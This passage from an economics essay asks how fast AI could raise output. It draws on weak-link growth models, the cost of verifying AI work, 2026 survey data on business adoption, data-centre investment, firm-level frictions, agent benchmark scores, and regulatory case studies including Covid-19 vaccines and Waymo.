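where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is that task's weight. They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because the scarcest ones then limit the total. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

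Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ = 0.5, and by only about 0.9% at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3 (they give 18%).

That surprisingly small figure depends on the assumption that nothing else changes, which means the displaced workers contribute nothing to the remaining tasks. In a simplified economy where labour is the only input, letting them move to those tasks changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ) and makes the gain much larger.

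| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Much therefore depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of many estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for labour. Two more recent papers they cite put it at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat all these figures as upper limits, because the estimates include the substitution that occurs when firms automate new tasks. They also point out that information technology's share of income in American private business rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect the share to fall if σ is below 1.

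Their history of automation supports the idea that coverage matters most. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The weak point is their measure of automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

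Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which produces better machines and more automation. In their first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (The infinity is a mathematical limit, not a forecast.) In both simulations, growth can explode only after machines take over the last of the tasks that hold it back.

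Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones will consider. The 10% and 13% figures probably come from different drafts, since Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change.

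Besiroglu goes further and thinks AI could multiply output by ten or a hundred while people still do a quarter of all tasks. In the labour-only economy above, a tenfold increase requires σ of about 0.4 and a hundredfold increase about 0.7, so his range roughly matches the higher estimates. At 0.3, output would increase about sevenfold. Whether a sevenfold increase is explosive depends on how long it takes. It adds about 10% a year to growth if spread over twenty years, but only 2% if spread over a century. Besiroglu accepts this, and says that for his opponents to be right, automation would have to take something like a century.

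Clancy argues that "a billion little bottlenecks" will slow the change. Crops need time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Some jobs leave no written record from which an AI could learn, and audiences still pay to see human performers. He thinks these bottlenecks would slow the change together, though no single one would be enough. Besiroglu replies that researchers with far more resources could run many experiments at once and replace some with simulations. Clancy fairly calls such replies speculative, but his own claim that the obstacles will persist is also a guess.

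### Checking the work

Even if AI does more of the work, people may still have to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this checking will become the main limit on growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found users first because a person can judge the output in seconds.

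Suppose an analyst takes nine hours to write a report and one hour to check it. By the bottleneck formula, an AI that writes a hundred times as fast makes the whole job about nine times as fast. But an analyst who did not write the report may need three hours to check it, which would make the job only about three times as fast.

The paper gives two reasons why checking work could become a bigger problem. People learn to check work partly by doing it, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will later be short of experienced reviewers. Using one AI to check another may not solve this, because similar systems may share the same blind spots. The paper's model is theoretical and doesn't measure how long checking takes, and it applies less to work that ordinary software can test.

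Unlike waiting for a crop to grow, checking AI's work is a step people can skip. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using AI whose work nobody has verified, because the firm gains immediately while others bear much of the risk. Output would then rise faster than verification allows, but some of it would be wrong. That possibility counts against the friction reply, because firms that skip the checks would deploy AI widely and change the world, though not necessarily for the better.

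### What to expect from intermediate AI

Given these mechanisms, intermediate AI should at first improve particular tasks far more than it raises total output. New firms should often gain more than old ones because they have no established processes to replace. Measured productivity may stagnate or fall while firms reorganise. If AI makes a service very cheap, that service will probably shrink as a share of the economy, so even a dramatic improvement in it may have little effect on total output.

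The arithmetic also gives a rough idea of what Christiano's four-year doubling would require. In the labour-only economy with σ = 0.3, output doubles if machines take over about 38% of all work at practically unlimited speed and all displaced workers move to the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year since 1950, or about 7% every four years. Doubling output in four years would require automation about seven times as fast, which would be hard to achieve with systems that still lack many human abilities, especially physical ones.

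Weak links may also make the eventual change more abrupt. Besiroglu points out that automating the last slow tasks releases the productivity gains they had been holding back, so output rises in a spurt. An economy could look ordinary through years of impressive AI progress and then change quickly, much as the friction reply predicts, even if no regulator caused the delay and AI capabilities didn't jump.

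Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker has to break only one link. One failure can destroy a whole system, as when a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to output and still help someone hack the financial system. World output could therefore be a poor measure of how much intermediate AI has changed security or politics.

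### Where AI differs from electric motors

David had already compared computers with electric motors in 1991, to explain why productivity was growing so slowly while computers spread. By the late 1980s, computers had spread about as far through American business as electric power had through American factories around 1900. But he and Wright warned that the resemblance might be a coincidence and should not be used to predict the future. The historical case showed only that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. They wrote that how fast a technology spreads depends on decisions people have yet to make.

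Unlike electric motors, software doesn't require the customer to build a new factory. A company can give an AI model to all its employees in a day, on computers they already have, and AI may also help with its own installation. Developers still have to build data centres and power supplies, but their customers avoid the most expensive part of the delay in electrification, which was waiting for buildings to wear out or for a boom to pay for new ones.

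A technology that is easy to buy can still change output slowly. Computers were easy to buy, but David and Wright argue that their general-purpose design was part of the reason they were hard to use well, because each business had to adapt them to its own tasks. A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot but keeps the same fees, staffing and approvals may get faster drafts, but it is doing something similar to factories that adopted group drive, in which one electric motor ran several machines through shafts and belts. Redesigning the firm means changing what clients pay for and how junior lawyers learn, and a software update will not settle how to do either.

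Besiroglu thinks AI will eventually avoid even this reorganisation. Past machines automated small parts of production and required costly changes to everything around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over a whole set of tasks at once and fit into the existing organisation much as a new employee would. But such an AI is at the far end of the intermediate range or beyond it. If a system can do only 70% of a job, managers still have to divide up the work, decide who answers for mistakes and find other useful work for the employee. Reorganisation is therefore likely to cost most while AI is worth using but can't yet take over whole jobs.

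## How far had AI spread by late 2026, and what had it changed?

By autumn 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI, and half of American employees used it at work at least occasionally. Most of those employees used it for a small part of their week. Most executives surveyed the previous winter had seen no effect on their firm's productivity or headcount. The clearest effect on the economy came from building data centres, which adds to output before anyone uses them.

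Surveys measure whether firms and workers use AI at all, how intensively they use it, and what effect it has. On the first measure, a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI handles all of its customer service. AI can therefore have many users and still change almost nothing.

### Counting the users

The main official series on AI use in the United States comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The share jumped to about 18%, although businesses had not suddenly changed how they used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption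 in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the new wording raised the figure for manufacturing by 159%.

Under the broader wording, the share rose by about two fifths, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to figures republished in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Health care, one of the industries Yudkowsky expected to resist AI, was slightly above the average at 27.6%, though the question covers billing and paperwork as well as treatment.

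The series may have broken again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the change to an executive order. The new question covers the same products as the old one, such as virtual customer-service agents, so a business that answers yes is not reporting that it uses superintelligence in the usual sense.

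Other researchers measure AI use differently. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026, as Kemp (2026) describes in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Allen also uses a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of American executives that gives more weight to firms with more employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for an AI product. The consulting firm McKinsey asks organisations whether they use AI in at least one function, and Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR reports its 2026 results in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026),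 a Census Bureau working paper, uses a set of questions added to the Bureau's survey.

| What the figure counts | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses using AI, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product | Sept 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
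| US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | Aug 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workforce employed at firms whose executives report using AI | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Organisations using AI in at least one function | 2026 | 88% | Lu, from McKinsey |

Part of this spread comes from whether estimates count all firms equally or weight them by employment. By Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they account for only 27% of employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. These large firms are also more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart of Census data up to early October 2026, 40.7% of them used it, against 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees. If 20% of small firms, 30% of mid-sized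 firms and 40% of large firms used AI, about 21% of all firms would use it, but those firms would employ 33% of the workforce.

Allen thinks differences in samples and in the unit counted are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. But when researchers weighted the Census data by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta survey's 78% from about the same time. Much of that gap must come from how the surveys word the question, which firms respond and who answers for them. Census respondents may still think only of substantial uses, because for years the Bureau asked about AI use in production. Senior executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. Surveys can also miss AI use, because some people use it inside specialised software without realising it, as the think tank EIG (2026) points out.

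British figures vary just as widely. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures reported in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). A British Chambers of Commerce survey found 54%, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*. The ONS also found that about 36% of workers in Britain and 43% in the United States used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026.

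The British government also commissions its own survey, published on 29 October as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026 and later spoke to 50 of them at length. The questions cover whether a business uses AI, how many of its staff do, how often, what it spends and what has changed. The report also separates "intensive adopters" from other users, which a simple count of users would not do.

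### How much they use it

Far more American employees used AI at work occasionally than daily. In August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup. Each figure had risen by three or four percentage points since February. At that pace, daily users would still be a minority of employees in 2030, though adoption often speeds up before it levels off.

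The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen reports a similar result from Atlanta, where 35% of respondents gave the most common answer, up to one hour a week, and another 29% used AI for one to five hours.

Firms that use AI mostly confine it to a few activities. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopting firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. The Next Web reported that the average British adopter used 1.6 AI tools. In November 2026, economists told the chair of the Federal Reserve that American use was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

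Light use would keep the total effect small even if AI were extremely helpful. Suppose a third of employees use it for 1.5 hours a week, and it doubles their speed during that time. Each gains 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or 3.75%, and the workforce as a whole gains about 1.2%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is 0.3% a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

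### Productivity and jobs

American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI had spread, according to a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The researchers think AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far, but they expect large and lasting effects later. They published the paper on 12 November 2026 but had done most of the analysis by June.

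Executives reported the same about their own firms. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% had seen no effect of AI on sales per employee over the previous three years. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. According to Lu, only 6% attributed more than 5% of their operating profit to AI.

Employees are more positive. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency. Both groups may be right. An employee who finishes a report an hour early raises sales per employee only if they spend that hour on something a customer will pay for. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks rather than in wider workplace systems. People are also poor judges of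 how much time a tool saves them, so the survey is better evidence that employees like AI than of how much more they produce.

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Over 90% of the executives in the four-country survey also reported no effect on employment.

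A small change in total employment can hide shifts between types of work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior financial executives, according to their column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. They found little sign of an overall decline in employment, but routine clerical work was shrinking and relative demand for skilled technical staff was growing. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. A firm that hires fewer graduates may also report no effect on its headcount, because nobody has lost a job.

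Firms that use AI more deeply seem more likely to cut jobs. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported AI-related decreases in employment, but decreases were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in it. This is a correlation, and firms that already planned to cut staff may have been quicker to invest. Still, the effects on employment at firms that use AI lightly may not predict the effects at firms that use it heavily.

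Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States, asked the same questions, thought AI would raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast for output amounts to less than 0.3% a year, while Christiano's slow takeoff requires about 19%. However, they made these forecasts before the models of 2026 came out, and managers who use AI for 1.5 hours a week may not be well placed to predict its effects.

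### Data centres and output before use

Output statistics count investment when it happens, so pouring concrete for a data centre adds to output that month, even if the building stands empty for a year. Spending on construction and equipment for AI can therefore raise growth well before AI makes any customer more productive, and this growth is not evidence that people are using AI.

American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of national output, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Yet Furman estimates that the boom in this spending had raised output by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He starts with the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which equals 1.3% of output, and assumes that imports account for three quarters of it. Statisticians count imported chips as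 investment but then subtract them because they were made abroad, so domestic production accounts for only about 0.3% of output.

Furman then fed the spending into a model that the Federal Reserve uses to analyse policy. The model allows for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment such as housing. In the model, the boom raises output by 0.3% and lowers unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Rising share prices also made households richer, which added to demand, and including this effect brings the increase in output to about 0.6%. Furman left out any gain from using AI, and he warns that this is only one model. If building stopped and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

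Christiano's measure is based on world output, which includes chips wherever they are made, so imports should not be subtracted. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so extra spending worth 1.3% of American output, accumulated over two years, is about 0.3% of the world's.

Investment may grow much further. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects spending of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of American output a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms. Five large technology companies raised their annual capital spending from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Their projected total for 2026 is over $800 billion, more than the cash their operations bring in. The projection depends on developers finding power,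 sites and lenders for their announced projects, and not all of them will.

Christiano predicted heavy investment of roughly this kind in 2021. So far this investment has not spread to the rest of the economy. Furman finds that American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factories, adjusted for construction costs, fell by 22% in a year. Carollo and colleagues report that AI has also pushed up some prices, including those of memory chips, by enough to affect overall inflation. People outside the industry therefore already feel some effects of AI, even if they don't use it.

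### What holds firms back once they have the tools

Most large firms can now buy AI easily, but many do not know what to do once they have it. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner for personnel executives. One participant had inherited a $10 million AI bill and no clear account of what the firm had got for it. A workplace consultant told Peck that at almost every company, individuals report gains but the organisation sees no result. In his example, AI has made it faster to write code but not to decide what the code should do.

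McKinsey's survey partly supports the idea that firms need to redesign work. According to Lu, companies with large profits from AI were three times as likely as others to have redesigned their procedures from end to end, and only 21% of adopters had done so. Lu concludes that the problem is organisation rather than technology. But the same figures imply that more than four in five of the companies that redesigned their procedures still did not make large profits from AI, so redesign may be necessary but is not enough. Some firms could also have redesigned their procedures after succeeding with AI, since finding a profitable use for it gives a firm good reason to reorganise around it.

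Firm-level data from Britain show a similar pattern. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares how firms are run with which technologies they adopt. Good management practices correlate more strongly with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that are good at setting targets, or that let lower levels of the organisation develop products, are more likely to use AI. This evidence is early, and well-run firms may simply have more work that suits AI. But all these firms can buy the same models, so better models alone would not obviously remove the difference in adoption.

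Some of the cost comes from connecting AI to the firm's other systems. An AI assistant can answer a customer's complaint only if it has access to the order, the delivery record and the refund policy. If those are in three old systems with separate permissions, an employee has to copy them into the assistant by hand, and the saving may disappear. Gallup finds that employees report larger gains when AI fits well into existing systems and when their managers actively support it.

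Other firms hold back deliberately. Banks worry about hackers, and about who pays if an AI agent buys something a customer did not want. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Such caution can be sensible, because a bank that moves first would bear the loss from a bad purchase, while a competitor that waits a year can learn from that bank's mistakes for free.

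Managers also have personal reasons to avoid redesigning their department's work, since they take the blame if it fails and may end up with a smaller department if it succeeds. Boards have begun to push back. One recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20–30% of their senior leaders because those leaders could not make the change. Anthropic's IPO filing also lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

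Most of these witnesses have a commercial interest in what they say. Consultants earn fees from reorganisation, recruiters earn them from replacing executives, and an AI company would rather blame its customers' habits than its product. Their accounts show that the obstacles exist, but are poor evidence of how large those obstacles are compared with the limits of the models.

### Whether the models can do the work

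Until recently, AI agents failed at nearly all paid work that they had to complete alone. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

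Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Few of the frictions inside a firm affect this test. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends with something a client can judge, and the agent doesn't need access to a company's old systems or a manager's support. Failures therefore mostly reflect a lack of capability. By that standard, AI could replace almost no one who did such work when the surveys of the winter of 2025–26 were taken.

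Even a large improvement in capability can save little time if checking is slow. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours. The firm gives it to the AI first, and a person checks the result. If it is not good enough, someone does the whole project from scratch. On average, the firm spends the following number of hours per project.

| Share of projects the AI completes | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 3 hours |
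|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| 21% | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 41.3% | 6.9 | 8.9 |

At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first wastes time, however willing the firm is to use it. At 21%, it saves time if checking takes one hour but wastes time if checking takes three. At 41.3%, it saves 31% of the time with one-hour checks and 11% with three-hour checks. The example understates AI's value because a failed attempt often contains something useful, but overstates it by assuming that the person checking always notices a failure.

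The newest models did less well in a trial by the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a bad sign for firms that hope to use AI to check work.

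Epoch studies AI and has strong reasons to use it, so habit and distrust are unlikely explanations. Its tasks are few and unusually demanding, and a draft that scores 82% may still save its staff a lot of time. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its real work. If benchmarks overstate what models can do in a job, part of the apparent gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it exists because models are less capable than their scores suggest.

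### Dividing the delay between causes

The relative importance of these explanations probably varies by finding. AI's limited capability is enough to explain the near absence of job losses up to early 2026. An agent that fails on 97.5% of freelance projects cannot replace many freelancers, whether or not regulation or managers' caution also slows adoption.

The limits of AI's capabilities explain much less about why three quarters of American businesses did not use AI at all in early October 2026. Other businesses use the same models every week for writing, searching for information and analysing documents, none of which requires an AI that can finish a project alone. Some non-users may have little to gain, but the Census figures do not distinguish a roofing firm with hardly any paperwork from an accountant who has not got round to trying AI.

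A firm that uses AI regularly and still sees no gain is the hardest case to interpret, because several causes would produce that result. The firm might use AI only lightly, check its output slowly, or not have reorganised its work. It might have paid for reorganisation but not yet benefited from it, a pattern called the J-curve. The model might also make too many mistakes.

No survey reports what percentage of AI's slow effect comes from each cause, and there may be no single answer because the causes multiply. Suppose AI is good enough for half of a firm's tasks, and managers hand over a third of those. AI then does a sixth of the firm's work. If AI became able to do every task but managers still handed over only a third, it would do a third of the work. If managers instead handed over every task AI can already do, it would do half. Reaching all of the work would take both changes. Better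 capability would close a fifth of the gap between a sixth and all of the work if it came first, but three fifths if it came after managers had started handing over everything AI could do.

Comparing how adoption and capability change over time is a better test of what limits adoption than a single year's survey. The share of businesses using AI rose by about two fifths in the eleven months to October 2026, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in roughly the same period. The two scales are not comparable, but the difference suggests that adoption does not follow capability closely from month to month. The model that scored 41.3% came out only on 9 November, after nearly all of the surveys described here. If adoption was limited mainly by missing capability, surveys in 2027 should show people using AI for many more hours and in many more functions. If they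 show the same 1.5 hours a week, the firms will have to be the main explanation.

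## What can laws and licences hold back?

Some organisations say they would use AI more if the law let them. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He wants AI to read mammograms first, so that radiologists check only the abnormal ones. If he is right about the software, regulation is the obstacle, and better models or management would not change who reads the scans.

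### How a rule keeps a working system out of use

Some products need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. In the United States, the FDA regulates imaging software as a medical device, and its requirements depend on whether a doctor also reads the scan, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). If a doctor still reads the scan and signs the report, the maker need only show that the software performs as well as a product already on the market. If no doctor reads it, the maker must also show that the software will reject blurred scans and any others it can't handle, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. A retrained model usually needs new approval, so hospitals tend to buy software that is behind the best available.

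Professional licensing reserves a task for qualified people. Clancy lists medicine, law, accounting, engineering, plumbing and cosmetology among the fields it covers. An AI may still be allowed to help, but the licensed person becomes a bottleneck. If a lawyer has to spend 20 minutes reading and signing each contract, each lawyer can send out at most three an hour, even if the AI drafts them in seconds. American states differ on how far to relax such rules. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, while in January 2026 Utah began letting an AI service renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

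Liability can prevent a use of AI that no law forbids. Mousa reports that American malpractice insurers often cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Under such policies, few hospitals can afford to let software issue reports without a physician's review. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease called IDx-DR, addressed this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics follow its instructions. Other makers could do the same, but only if they trust their products enough to bear the losses.

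Building and land-use permits delay anything that needs a site, including solar farms, power lines and factories. An AI can speed up the design and paperwork, but neighbours can still object and courts can take years to hear their cases. Outright bans may stay in place even when there is evidence that a product works. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until June 2025.

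### How much of the economy the rules cover

In January 2023, the economist Eli Dourado asked in *Heretical thoughts on AI* what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He examined four large sectors and concluded that their main obstacles were political. Land-use rules keep housing expensive in big cities. Energy companies struggle to get permission to build. In transport, the government had opposed cutting even one crew member from cargo trains. In health, he noted that the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and blamed most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. He thought AI was sure to disrupt media, which needs no permits, but media is only about 2% of world output.

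Dourado did not add up his four sectors' shares of national output. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes these shares by industry, and in recent years they have been roughly as follows.

| Sector | Industries counted | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Real estate and construction | 18% |
| Health | Health care and social assistance | 8% |
| Energy | Utilities, oil, gas and mining | 3% |
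| Transport | Transport and warehousing | 3–4% |
| Total | | About a third |

The total passes 40% if health is measured by what Americans spend on it, which includes drugs, equipment and insurance.

If this third of the economy did not grow at all, the rest would have to grow by about 26% a year, instead of 19%, to double total output in four years. That is harder but does not rule out Christiano's slow takeoff. The regulated third would hold back growth more if the sectors' outputs are poor substitutes for one another. With Jones and Tonetti's formula and their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making the other two thirds of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by only 60% if displaced workers stayed idle. If they could all move into the regulated third, output would rise to almost five times its original level. The same licensing rules that keep AI from practising medicine therefore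 also limit growth by keeping redundant accountants from retraining quickly as nurses.

However, a third is a poor estimate of how much AI the law blocks. Rules cover particular tasks rather than whole industries. A clinic barred from using AI to diagnose patients can still use it for billing. Rules also protect some work outside the four sectors, notably in law, finance and education. And much of the housing figure is the rental value of homes people already occupy, which AI could increase only by getting more or better homes built.

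Growth could also come from outside the regulated sectors. One reply in the discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* calculates that the semiconductor industry alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or by about 2030 if it doubled every year. This resembles Christiano's case for chips and data centres. But chip plants and the power stations that supply them need permits too, so land-use rules would still affect the industry.

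### Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 was a nearly exact test of Yudkowsky's claim that permission, rather than design, delays a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and by 13 January the American biotechnology company Moderna had settled the sequence for its vaccine. The FDA authorised the vaccine 340 days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
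|---|---|---|
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, for safety, dose and immune response | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Final trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is about right, since an instant vaccine design would have saved two or three days in eleven months. But his description of the rest as bureaucratic delay doesn't fit, because the FDA took only 18 days to decide, about 5% of the total, while trials took 259 days, or 76%. In the final trial, about 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. Better design software could not have shortened that wait. By the main analysis, 196 people had fallen ill, 185 of whom had received the placebo.

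Emergency powers shortened several of the other delays. They let the FDA authorise the vaccine once half the volunteers had been followed for at least two months. For full approval, it wanted about six months of follow-up. The government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna could prepare for mass production during the trials. It also shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits. Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine to be developed, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

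Moderna received full approval on 31 January 2022, more than 13 months after the emergency authorisation. The authorisation itself saved at most that much time, because the company would have applied for full approval sooner without it. The episode suggests that governments can cut years from an approval when they are frightened and willing to pay, but that testing a physical product on people still takes most of a year. Saving years matters a great deal if takeoff lasts only about four years.

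### Self-driving cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), or 13 metropolitan areas by another count (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Waymo does not publish the size of its fleets, but California requires it to report its rides. It provided 1.53 million rides there in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If each of California's roughly 39 million people makes two or three trips a day, Waymo provides roughly one in 2,000 of those trips.

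The history of Waymo's service suggests that most of the delay was technical. Google began the project in 2009. Arizona welcomed test cars from 2015 and explicitly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel from March 2018, but Waymo did not offer such rides to the general public there until October 2020, two and a half years later. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises an explanation by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that driving produces many rare situations, such as a box falling off the lorry in front, and a system needs experience of those as well as of ordinary roads.

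Regulators delayed Waymo longer in California. The company began carrying its own staff around San Francisco without a driver in March 2022 and received permission to charge the public for driverless rides in August 2023. Even if the cars had been fully ready in March 2022, waiting for permission would account for about 17 months of a project that was 14 years old by August 2023.

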